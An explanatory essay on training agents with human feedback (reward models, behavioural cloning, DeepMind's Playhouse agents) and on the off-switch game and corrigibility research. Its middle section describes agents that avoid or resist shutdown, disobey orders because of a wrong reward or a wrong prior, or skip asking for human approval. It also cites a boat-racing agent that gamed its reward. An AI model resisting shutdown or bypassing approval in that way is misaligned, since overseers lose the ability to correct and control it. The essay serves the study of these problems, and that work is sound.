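# Why agents trained on human interaction data depend on human feedback

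## Policies, interaction data and feedback

An agent is a program that takes in a situation and chooses an action, such as a chat assistant writing a reply, a coding assistant proposing an edit or a robot moving its arm. Developers train many of these agents on interaction data, which records what people and agents did and said as people interacted with each other or with an agent. Many developers then add human feedback, which is any human response they use to judge an agent's action, such as a rating, correction, click or reply. The agent learns a range of actions from the interaction data, and the feedback determines which of them it takes more often.

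Some agents need no human judgement of this kind. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) cites agents that learned to play StarCraft and Dota from wins and losses, which computer code can calculate. Developers can combine such a score with self-play, in which an agent trains without people, against or alongside copies of itself. Most everyday requests have no score that code can calculate.

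A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation, or state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a function from each state to a probability for every available action. For example, a person at a desk might tell a household assistant with a robot arm to "put the cup near me" (adapted from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, 2022, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The state is everything the assistant can observe at that moment, including the words, the desk, the cup and the chair. An action is a movement of the arm or a sentence, such as a question about which side of the desk to use. In this state, the policy might give a 70% probability to putting the cup by the person's right hand, 20% to putting it by the left hand, and 10% to asking.

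A reward is the number that a training algorithm tries to increase. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat, which earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. That rule fits in a line of code, but nobody has an equivalent line for the cup. If a programmer rewarded short distances between the cup and the person, the best-scoring action would be to press the cup against the person's chest. DeepMind gives a similar example, in which someone wants a ball "close to" a box. Inside the box is technically closest, but probably not what the speaker meant. Distance in these examples is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about.

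### Three jobs for human data

A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task. A few hundred recordings of one person asking for a cup and another fetching it contain many details that no one would think to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Demonstrations show which actions are possible and usual, but they do not rank them. If one helper sets the cup down on top of the person's papers, nothing in the data marks that placement as worse than the careful ones.

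Feedback supplies the ranking. The person sees the cup on the left, then on the right, and picks the position they prefer. Lambert's practical reason for collecting such judgements is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) classes comparisons and ratings as evaluative feedback. It also lists corrective feedback (a direct fix), guidance (instructions, critiques or demonstrations that the person volunteers) and implicit feedback, which the agent infers from what people do, such as sliding the cup to the other side of the keyboard without comment.

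Corrections both demonstrate and evaluate behavior. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of anything the agent did, whereas a correction improves on the agent's own imperfect attempt. For example, a person who pushes a robot's arm to a better position shows it an action and also ranks that action above the one the robot chose.

People also react to what the assistant does. Once the cup is on the desk, the person reaches for it, moves a chair, or says "no, the other side", and the assistant faces a new situation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that produces the next situation from the present one and the agent's action. Real users are an irregular transition function because they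 rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

A recording of a person cannot react to what a new agent does. The Interactive Agents Team describe a set-up in which they replay a recorded person's instructions while a new agent acts freely. If the agent asks a clarifying question, the recording continues and the question goes unanswered. One substitute is a user simulator, a model that produces the user's side of a conversation and sometimes the user's rating as well. Another option is to leave reactions out. Lambert explains that in the standard set-up for chat models, prompts come from a stored dataset and the model's answer has no effect on the next prompt. Someone may judge the answer, but no user replies to it.

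### How a response changes the policy

Behavioural cloning means training a policy to predict the action a person took in the same situation. The developer collects pairs of situations and human actions, then adjusts the network to make the human's action more probable in each situation. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the demonstrator put the cup by the right hand and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; at 0.8 it falls to about 0.22. The method uses no reward and assumes that the demonstrator acted well, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, names covariate shift, where the situations the agent meets in use differ from those in the data, as one of the main obstacles. If a slightly clumsy grasp tips the cup over and no demonstrator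 ever tipped one over, the policy has no example to copy. The problem is more the coverage of the data than imitation itself. *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, but it also reports that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes actions that led to higher reward more probable. It searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a whole episode, often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent must sometimes try actions it has not tried before, so it can find a placement that no demonstrator used, or one that nobody wanted. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020)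 describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to hit targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because the targets gave more reward.

The source of the training data matters as much as the algorithm. On-policy data come from the policy now being trained, not from an earlier policy or a person. Lambert notes that people who train language models often use the term more loosely, for data from the same family of models. Logged data are stored records of past actions and responses, so they don't show how a person would respond to a new action. If the assistant put every cup in the log on the desk, the log contains no response to a cup handed over directly, and any estimate of how people would respond is extrapolation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes offline feedback, where the developer has only a fixed set of judgements,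 from online feedback, where the developer can collect new ones as the policy changes. Offline data are cheaper, and producing them doesn't require exposing people to an untested agent.

Companies with many users can also run an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions. For example, half the households get an assistant that always asks which side, and half get one that guesses. Because the households were assigned at random, a difference in their responses that is too large to be chance must come from the versions. Both versions are also tested on real people, who can react to what the assistant does. But the test only shows which version does better on the measure the company chose, such as how many cups people pick up within a minute.

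A training algorithm can use a human response directly as a number, with 1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe systems that add this number to a reward the environment already provides, and others that use it as the only reward. They also note that a person always responds some time after the action, so "good" might refer to the grasp, the placement or the whole errand. Basic reinforcement learning may also need millions of attempts, which is more than anyone will watch.

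Hence the reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict the reward people would give. The commonest kind learns from comparisons. It assigns each action a score r, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 0.5, and a one-point lead raises it to about 0.73 for the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made, and reinforcement learning then raises the policy's score under the reward model. The reward model only approximates human preferences, so a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Developers therefore commonly penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the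 policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Others use an LLM judge, a language model that scores an agent's output in place of a person, so no human has responded to that output.

### Four senses of "preference"

Papers on all these methods refer to learning human preferences, but what a person does, what they say they like and what they later wish had happened can differ. Suppose the cup holds coffee and it is ten at night. The person drinks whatever is within reach and, when asked, says they like having the cup there. The next morning, after a bad night, they wish the assistant had left it in the kitchen. Whether the coffee harmed them is a separate question, and a sleep record may be better evidence on that than the person's own account.

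Revealed preferences are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences from what they say when asked. Behaviour is plentiful and easy to record, but hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the user's hidden preference from the signal a company observes, such as copying a reply, and from whether the user bothers to respond. Users copy a reply only if they like it and make the effort, so a missing copy may mean that they disliked the reply or just that they didn't bother to copy it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, no observer can work out from behaviour both what a person prefers and how rational they are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that people choose things that harm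 them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and that people with few opportunities learn to want less.

Asking people what they want also has problems. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight and gets an extremely long layover, which they hadn't thought to rule out. In their experiment, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent. The agent predicted 74% of a person's later choices from their earlier choices and 71% from their written instructions. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found a wider gap. Users ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The strongest predictor was the effort a task required. Both studies use choices as the standard of accuracy, which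 favours choices over stated preferences. They are good evidence that the two differ, but they don't show which serves people better.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines endorsement on reflection as the degree to which a person still supports what happened when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end. The answer depends on whether "the end" is a minute later or a year later. Gabriel discusses a related idea, the preferences a person would have if they were rational and informed. Nobody can observe these preferences without first correcting the ones people actually show.

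Benefit is what is good for the person, regardless of what they chose, said or came to think. Gabriel lists health, security, autonomy and social relationships among its usual components. To measure it, *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes that developers follow up with willing users days or weeks later, because satisfaction within a single session is too short-term a measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things but are not themselves the proper target of alignment.

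The word "preference" can mean any of the four, and a rating that someone gives seconds after reading a reply is at best good evidence for one or two of them. Each of the nine cases that follow therefore comes with a statement of which sense the developers or researchers measured, and with the same three questions:

1. Who responded? It may have been a paid rater, a customer, a user simulator or an LLM judge.
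2. To what did they respond? A person may have judged the current policy's action, an older policy's or another person's, and may have seen one reply or everything that came of it.
3. Did real people check the result? A higher score from a reward model or a simulator leaves open whether the person at the desk, with the new policy running, got the cup where they wanted it.

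## The off-switch game: when an agent gains by waiting for a human answer

The first of the nine cases is a game theory argument, with no data or trained network, about why an agent might gain by letting a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the worry that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has turned it off. The paper shows that this reason can disappear if the agent is unsure what the person wants. The argument applies to any request for approval, even without a literal switch.

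In the game, an agent is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The person knows U and the agent doesn't, though it has a probability distribution over the possible values. The agent's own payoff is also U, so the two never have opposing interests. The agent moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which gives both of them U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives both of them 0.
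- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for U, or switches the agent off, for 0.

In the off-switch game, the person responds to an action the agent has proposed but not yet taken, and the response determines whether the agent takes it. Most feedback comes after an action and changes what the agent does next time. The result is a theorem about a hypothetical person and has not been tested with real people. The model also uses one number, U, for all four senses of "preference": what the person would choose, what they would say they prefer, what they would later endorse, and what would benefit them. What the person chooses differs from the other three only when they make a mistake.

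### The value of an answer

Suppose first that the person always judges correctly. If U is positive, they allow the action and both get U. If U is negative, they switch the agent off and both get 0. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

An agent that doesn't ask has to make one choice to cover every possible value of U. Acting yields E[U] on average and switching off yields 0, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). But max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than either alternative:

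E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever U might be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as in the standard decision theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision.

Suppose the household assistant finds a stack of old papers where the cup should go, and could shred them. Shredding is worth +10 if the person has finished with the papers and −20 if they still need them. The assistant estimates a 0.6 probability that the person has finished with them.

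- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the assistant can't ask, it should leave the papers alone. Asking is better than leaving them alone by 6, because it lets the useful shredding go ahead, and better than shredding at once by 8, because it prevents the harmful shredding. The answer is worth 6, the smaller of the two gains, because the assistant would otherwise have chosen the better alternative and left the papers alone.

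### When asking stops paying

People make mistakes, so suppose the person only glances at the stack and answers wrongly 20% of the time, whether or not they need the papers. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for such cases. It needs five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each case. (Their printed theorem has a wrong subscript in the last term, which the proof gets right.) Here it gives

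0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

If the human answers wrongly at rate e, waiting yields 6 − 14e on average, which reaches 0 when e is about 43%. Above that rate, the assistant does better to switch off. The threshold is below 50% because shredding loses 2 on average, and someone who answers by tossing a coin would approve half of all shreddings, good and bad alike.

If the assistant is instead 95% sure that the person has finished with the papers, shredding at once yields 8.5 and waiting for the same fallible person yields 7.4. Out of 100 such stacks, the person would wrongly save 19 and rightly save 4. Wrongly saving a stack is only half as bad as wrongly shredding one, but there are nearly five times as many wrong saves as right ones, so the assistant no longer gains by asking. With a 20% error rate, waiting is the best choice only while the assistant's confidence is between about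 33% and 89%.

The result therefore holds only if the agent is uncertain what the person wants and the person's answer carries information about it. If the person approved with a fixed probability regardless of U, the value of waiting would lie between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so waiting could not beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's opinion of its driving is uninformative.

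They also combine the two conditions in one formula, for an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The person allows the action with probability π(U), which follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, so mistakes are likeliest when little is at stake. The agent's gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly the answer depends on U, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is the average loss that overruling would cause if it were random.

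An agent with no idea what a person wants is useless to them, so designers should not simply make agents as uncertain as possible. In the paper's calculations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

Questions also take up people's time. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug or touches a couch cushion. It would rarely do anything unwelcome, but nobody would want to own a robot that asked so often. If interrupting the person lowers the payoff by more than 3.2, the assistant in the example should leave the papers alone without asking.

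### Fallible people and mistaken models

If people make mistakes, an agent might do better to work out what they want than to do what they say. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or not (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017). They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that estimates the person's preferences from the orders and acts on that estimate gets more reward than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

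That advantage assumes the robot has a good model of what people care about. When Milli and colleagues left out features that mattered to the simulated person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a purely obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a purely obedient one. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own method would have followed an order if it were the first. If the rate is well below 100%, its model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

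*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more basic failure, in which the agent disobeys the person because its reward function is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's goal by interacting with them. In Carey's game, a risky action has a payoff of 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one has a payoff of 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the agent's reward function, so that the agent calculates +54 where the true payoff is −50. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. The error and the −50 outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is larger than the game's highest payoff of 2.

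Carey adds that a wrong prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) can do the same damage. In the shredding example, suppose the true chance that the person has finished with the papers is 60%, but the assistant starts out 95% sure. It expects 8.5 from shredding and 7.4 from asking, so it shreds the papers without asking, even though the person is just as informative as before. Shredding earns −2 on average, while asking would have earned 3.2.

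Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that shuts the agent down on command even if the rest of the program is wrong. In his game, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command raises the expected payoff to 0.9, although a faulty agent will avoid the situations where the command works if it can. In a comment on their post, Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that as far as Gleave knows the original authors never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Both points are fair, but the theorem leaves out the cases in which a designer has made a mistake, which are the cases an off switch is meant for.

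### An agent that has learned all it can

An assistant that has watched someone sort papers for a year may have little left to ask. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that learning by observation undermines deference even before then. An agent that expects to learn more by observing people may calculate that its best plan is to avoid shutdown now, collect the evidence and then act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves this out, since the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's reply to CHAI. MIRI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI is the group at the University of California, Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

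Freedman and Gleave show that the problem appears when the game has more than one round. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the agent can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. The agent correctly infers that the action was bad, but 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the other. They fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational person would then choose "off" only if no remaining action was worth taking, so the agent would have no reason to resist, although this depends on the person being right.

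How much this matters depends on what the agent ends up believing. Arbital concedes that if the agent's prior reliably led it to the right values, people could safely let it act on them, and Gleave accepts that deference might be unnecessary once an agent has learned someone's preferences perfectly. The danger is an agent that has stopped learning and is wrong, such as one so sure you love vanilla ice cream that it treats your request for chocolate as a mistake. So the objection is largely the same as Carey's, that the agent's starting assumptions have to be right.

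Watching people may also leave questions that only an answer can settle. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent cannot become certain of a goal from one observed action if that action is also a best choice under another goal. Suppose someone clears the right side of a desk. If they want a cup there, clearing that side is the only sensible move, but if they are just tidying, they might equally have started on the left. An agent that began with even odds should now assign a probability of two-thirds to their wanting the cup there, so it would still gain something by asking where the cup should go.

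### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code is of the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

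| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The person then does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it gains 2, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and avoid the crash. This raises the average payoff to 7/4, even though the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

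Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision with no loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. This happened in the best joint strategy for a variant with three operating-system versions, where more detail about the person's own version made it worthwhile to save questions for the one type of code that could cause a crash.

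Skipping the question raises the shared payoff in these examples, so it isn't obviously a fault. The authors reply that the payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise it is still a concern. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate objective that always outweighs the task reward, and claims guarantees for games with many steps and private information. The agent then defers because its designer ranked deference first, rather than because the answer is useful.

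### Ideal reasoners and trained networks

All these results describe an ideal reasoner, which keeps a probability for every possible value of U, updates those probabilities correctly and picks the choice with the highest expected value. Carey notes that doing this over all possible value functions is intractable, so designers will have to approximate it. Garber and colleagues say their results cover only agents that find the best strategy. The game also assumes that the agent cannot influence the human's answer, but some trained agents learn to do so.

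A trained network might not represent uncertainty about what a person wants. In the earlier cup example, the policy gave a 10% probability to asking which side of the desk to use. Behavioural cloning would produce that figure if people in the recordings asked about a tenth of the time, without calculating what the answer was worth. Reinforcement learning would then raise or lower it depending on how the reward model scored questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward, for example because no user replies to its questions, can replace its uncertainty with an average over the possible rewards and behave the same. Developers who want a trained agent to ask at the right moments therefore have to include such questions in its data or reward them, and check whether it asks when people have something useful to tell it.

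## DeepMind's Playhouse agents: imitation first, human ratings second

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained neural networks to help people in a simulated house. The networks first copied recordings of people and then learned from human ratings. Unlike the ideal reasoner in the off-switch game, these agents chose movements and words directly from a small image and some text. The largest network had 165 million parameters, far fewer than the language models that today's agents build on. The work is still a useful case because one team carried out every step, from recording people together to letting people test the finished agent.

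### Recording instructors and helpers

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the first version. Two people controlled robots in a "Playroom" of toys and furniture, which the computer rearranged for every episode. The instructor (or "setter") received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around and typed a request that fitted it. The helper (or "solver") tried to carry it out. Using 24 basic prompts, the team collected 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes, with 320,144 different requests.

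The recordings show what people did, but only partly what they meant. In one episode, the instructor looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked for the object next to the magenta table. The helper lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table, and the team counted the episode as a success. Copying this helper would not teach a network that the instructor probably meant the aeroplane.

The team started with copying because a clone that already does something sensible gives raters both successes and failures to judge. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success, and hundreds of identical bad ratings don't help the agent tell one attempt from another. Raters could compare failures with each other, but the team expected that to be slow too.

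*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) moved the project to the Playhouse, which had several rooms. Episodes now lasted five minutes, with about four requests each, and the recordings totaled 2.94 years of play.

### Where copying falls short

In the 2020 experiments, raters watched videos of agents responding to recorded requests. Agents trained only by behavioural cloning succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 57% for the best agent and more than 90% for human helpers. The best agent had also learned to match words with images and had practised in the room, where a second network rewarded it for reaching situations that looked like those in the human recordings. That network had only learned to tell people from agents, so the reward used no human ratings. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that practice made agents better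 at the tasks but worse at predicting what the recorded people did next.

The 2021 agent was trained without this kind of practice. It had more data and a better network, and cloning plus the word-matching exercise gave it a success rate of over 70% with live instructors, or 75% of the human rate. (The abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself.) Training aimed to reduce the agent's prediction error, but that error was still a poor guide to quality. When the team stopped training at the point where the agent best predicted recordings it had not seen, people rated it lower than when training continued.

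One reason is that errors build up. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that a clone with an error rate of ε in the situations its demonstrator met can make as many as T²ε errors in an episode of T steps.

Suppose the household assistant makes a wrong movement once in 1,000 steps, and fetching a cup takes 100 steps. If it recovered immediately from every error, it would average 0.1 wrong steps per errand. But an error may take it somewhere no demonstrator went, and if it never recovers, the average rises to about 5 wrong steps. The worst-case limit is 10, or 40 for an errand twice as long. Clones that can recover from errors do much better.

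Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The developer trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it act.
2. An expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken there.
3. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process.

They prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a total loss only about uTε higher than the expert's. ε is the error rate the best single policy could achieve in the situations reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can quickly correct the mistake, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. If the assistant has dropped the cup down a stairwell, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better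 than before.

DAgger would be hard to use in the Playhouse because an expert would have to label several mouse movements a second. The team's 2022 paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a similar method. In some episodes, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was failing, finished the task and handed control back. Raters judged these episodes too, but the team continued to clone from episodes between two people.

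A model can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, and more of the same recordings won't fix this fault, which Ortega and colleagues (2021) describe in *Shaking the foundations*. Suppose the instructors in the recordings pointed at one of two cups to show which they wanted, but the data left out the pointing. A clone trained on this data picks a cup at random, say the blue one. Because the helpers in the recordings picked up the blue cup only when the instructor wanted it, the clone then acts as if the person certainly wants blue, although the chance is still one half. It also has no reason to ask which cup the person wants.

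To avoid this problem, Ortega and colleagues treat each action as an intervention, so that the agent learns about the task only from the action's effects, such as the person saying "no, the other one". The problem doesn't arise if the data include everything that influenced both the demonstrators' actions and what happened next. The Playhouse papers don't measure how often their agents made this mistake, but *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* cites the argument and says it is unclear whether current methods can work out the intentions behind recorded behaviour.

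### Turning marks into a reward

In 2022, people gave instructions to the Interactive Agents Team's imitation-trained agent, and raters watched recordings of what it did. The raters clicked on moments when the agent made progress towards the instructor's goal or moved away from it. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck was progress and knocking over other objects was regress. A relevant question also counted as progress, such as asking "The white or the red one?" when the instructor said to put the ball in the box and there were two balls.

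Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode, and most episodes had only one rater. Some episodes were between two people, and in others a person took over from the agent. The marks record stated judgements, but raters were judging from a video whether the agent was doing what someone had asked, which is different from the instructor saying what they liked.

The usual comparisons between two attempts at a task didn't suit the Playhouse, where two episodes could have different rooms, requests and conversations. The team therefore compared moments within one episode, in a method it calls inter-temporal Bradley-Terry. The reward model predicts a utility at each moment from everything the agent has seen and heard so far. Let u₁ be the utility at an earlier moment and u₂ the utility at a later one. If there are only positive marks between them, the later moment is the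 preferred one, and the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities as the scores, gives that preference the probability

P(later over earlier) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₂ − u₁)).

If there are only negative marks between them, the earlier moment is preferred and the two utilities change places in the formula. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability of the preferred moment. If there are no marks, a penalty keeps the two utilities close together, and if there are marks of both kinds, the model ignores the pair. (This is the form in the paper's appendix; the equation in the main text has different signs.)

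The reward for each step is the change in predicted utility:

reward = utility after the step − utility before it.

Suppose someone asks for a cup, and the assistant picks it up, drops it, then retrieves it and puts it by the person's hand. The model might predict these utilities:

| Step | Rater's mark | Utility before | Utility after | Reward | Probability of the preferred moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
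| Picks up the cup | Positive | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| Drops it | Negative | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.65 |
| Puts it by the person's hand | Positive | 0.4 | 2.0 | +1.6 | 0.83 |

Further training on these marks would raise all three probabilities. The rewards add up to 2.0, which is the final utility minus the first. Before discounting, an assistant that kept picking up and dropping the cup would therefore gain nothing unless the model predicted a higher utility each time.

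The marks don't show how much each event matters. There is a positive and a negative mark between the start and the moment after the drop, so the model isn't trained on that pair of moments. It predicts that the assistant is still slightly better off than at the start, 0.4 against 0, which it must have learned from other episodes.

The team also generated some bad examples automatically. For about a third of the episodes, a program replaced the instruction or the agent's reply with one from another episode, which almost always made the behaviour wrong. The reward model therefore learned about failure partly from a rule the developers wrote.

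Marking small steps can also make an agent short-sighted. If the agent has to move a vase to reach the cup, and raters usually mark moving a vase as regress, the agent may not move it. The team's discount factor of 0.96 makes the agent more short-sighted, because a reward 50 steps away counts for 13% as much as an immediate one.

### Practising with a recorded instructor

The agent practised with replays of recorded instructors in the same rooms, because reinforcement learning was too slow and unstable to use with live ones. The team calls this method "setter-replay" and had introduced it in 2020. Self-play was hard to apply because the instructor and the helper had different roles and there was no rule for assigning rewards.

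A recorded instructor can't answer the agent's questions, so the agent can learn that asking earns reward but not when an answer is worth waiting for. In the 2020 tests, the best agent did slightly better with live instructors than with recorded ones, 59% against 57%. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* suggests a possible reason, which is that a recorded instructor can't move out of the agent's way.

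The agent started as a copy of the clone. Half of each training batch came from practice with recorded instructors and the other half from recordings of two people, which the agent continued to imitate. This imitation kept pulling it towards human behaviour while reinforcement learning raised its predicted utility. The team also penalised the agent for moving away from the original clone, but found that only the part of the policy that decided when to speak needed this penalty.

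The team also tried replacing the recording with an early simulator, a network trained on human records to imitate instructors. Agents trained with it did as well with live instructors as agents trained with the recording, but did worse on difficult requests.

### What people thought of the result

People tested the finished agent by giving it instructions for five minutes and judging whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, which the Interactive Agents Team reported as 92% of human level in some parts of its paper and 93% in others. It also finished tasks faster than the clone. Because the instructors were also the judges, the test measured whether they were satisfied at the time. The team didn't ask them what they thought later or whether they had benefited, though there may have been little to ask about tasks involving toy ducks.

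The team also ran automatic tests, including one called "Position", in which the agent had to put one object next to another. Further cloning no longer improved the agent's score on this test, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. Even a clone with more than twice as many parameters did worse than the agent trained on feedback. The gains from reinforcement learning were larger for movement than for language.

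These comparisons support adding human feedback to cloning, but they don't show that ratings are the best use of people's time. The team didn't train the clone on an equivalent amount of extra demonstrations, and it had found in 2021 that more demonstrations improved performance.

Another agent learned from scripted rewards on six automatic tasks, such as lifting an object or counting, and did well on them. The team then tested each agent in 162 situations from episodes in which people had tried to think of difficult requests, and raters judged the results. The agent trained on scripted rewards scored poorly, presumably because it couldn't cope with the variety of requests.

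The comparison isn't entirely even, since this agent had practised six kinds of request while the other had practised a wide range of human ones. It shows that six scripts were too narrow, but it doesn't show that every coded reward would fail. Writing enough good scripts is difficult, though. The 2021 agent's developers found that a program checking an object's colour might reject "cyan" or "sky blue", and that correcting how they scored counting could change the result by up to 30%.

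### Ratings need updating

The 2022 paper warns that a reward model is useful only for behaviour close to that of the current policy. Raters judge the behaviour they see, and reinforcement learning then changes it. The agent may reach situations that no rater has judged, just as an agent trained by imitation may reach situations that no demonstrator recorded.

In a 2020 experiment, the team trained a network on episodes between two people only, to predict whether raters would call an episode a success. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, which is 50% for guessing) was 82% on new human episodes but only 62% on episodes by the best agent. The network could still tell better agents from worse ones, because errors on single episodes partly cancel out in an average. But reinforcement learning rewards the agent for individual attempts, so those errors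 affect what it learns.

The obvious response is to collect new ratings as the agent changes. The 2022 team tried this with one task, building towers. People instructed the clone in 55,000 episodes, raters marked them, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent. People then instructed the new agent in another 66,000 episodes, which the team added to the earlier data before repeating the training.

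The agent improved in each round, and after the second it scored higher than people did on a tower-building test. But the second reward model was trained on more than twice as many episodes as the first, and on more recent ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of newer data. The team called it a proof of concept and left open how much data each round needs.

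### SIMA 2: letting a model set and judge the tasks

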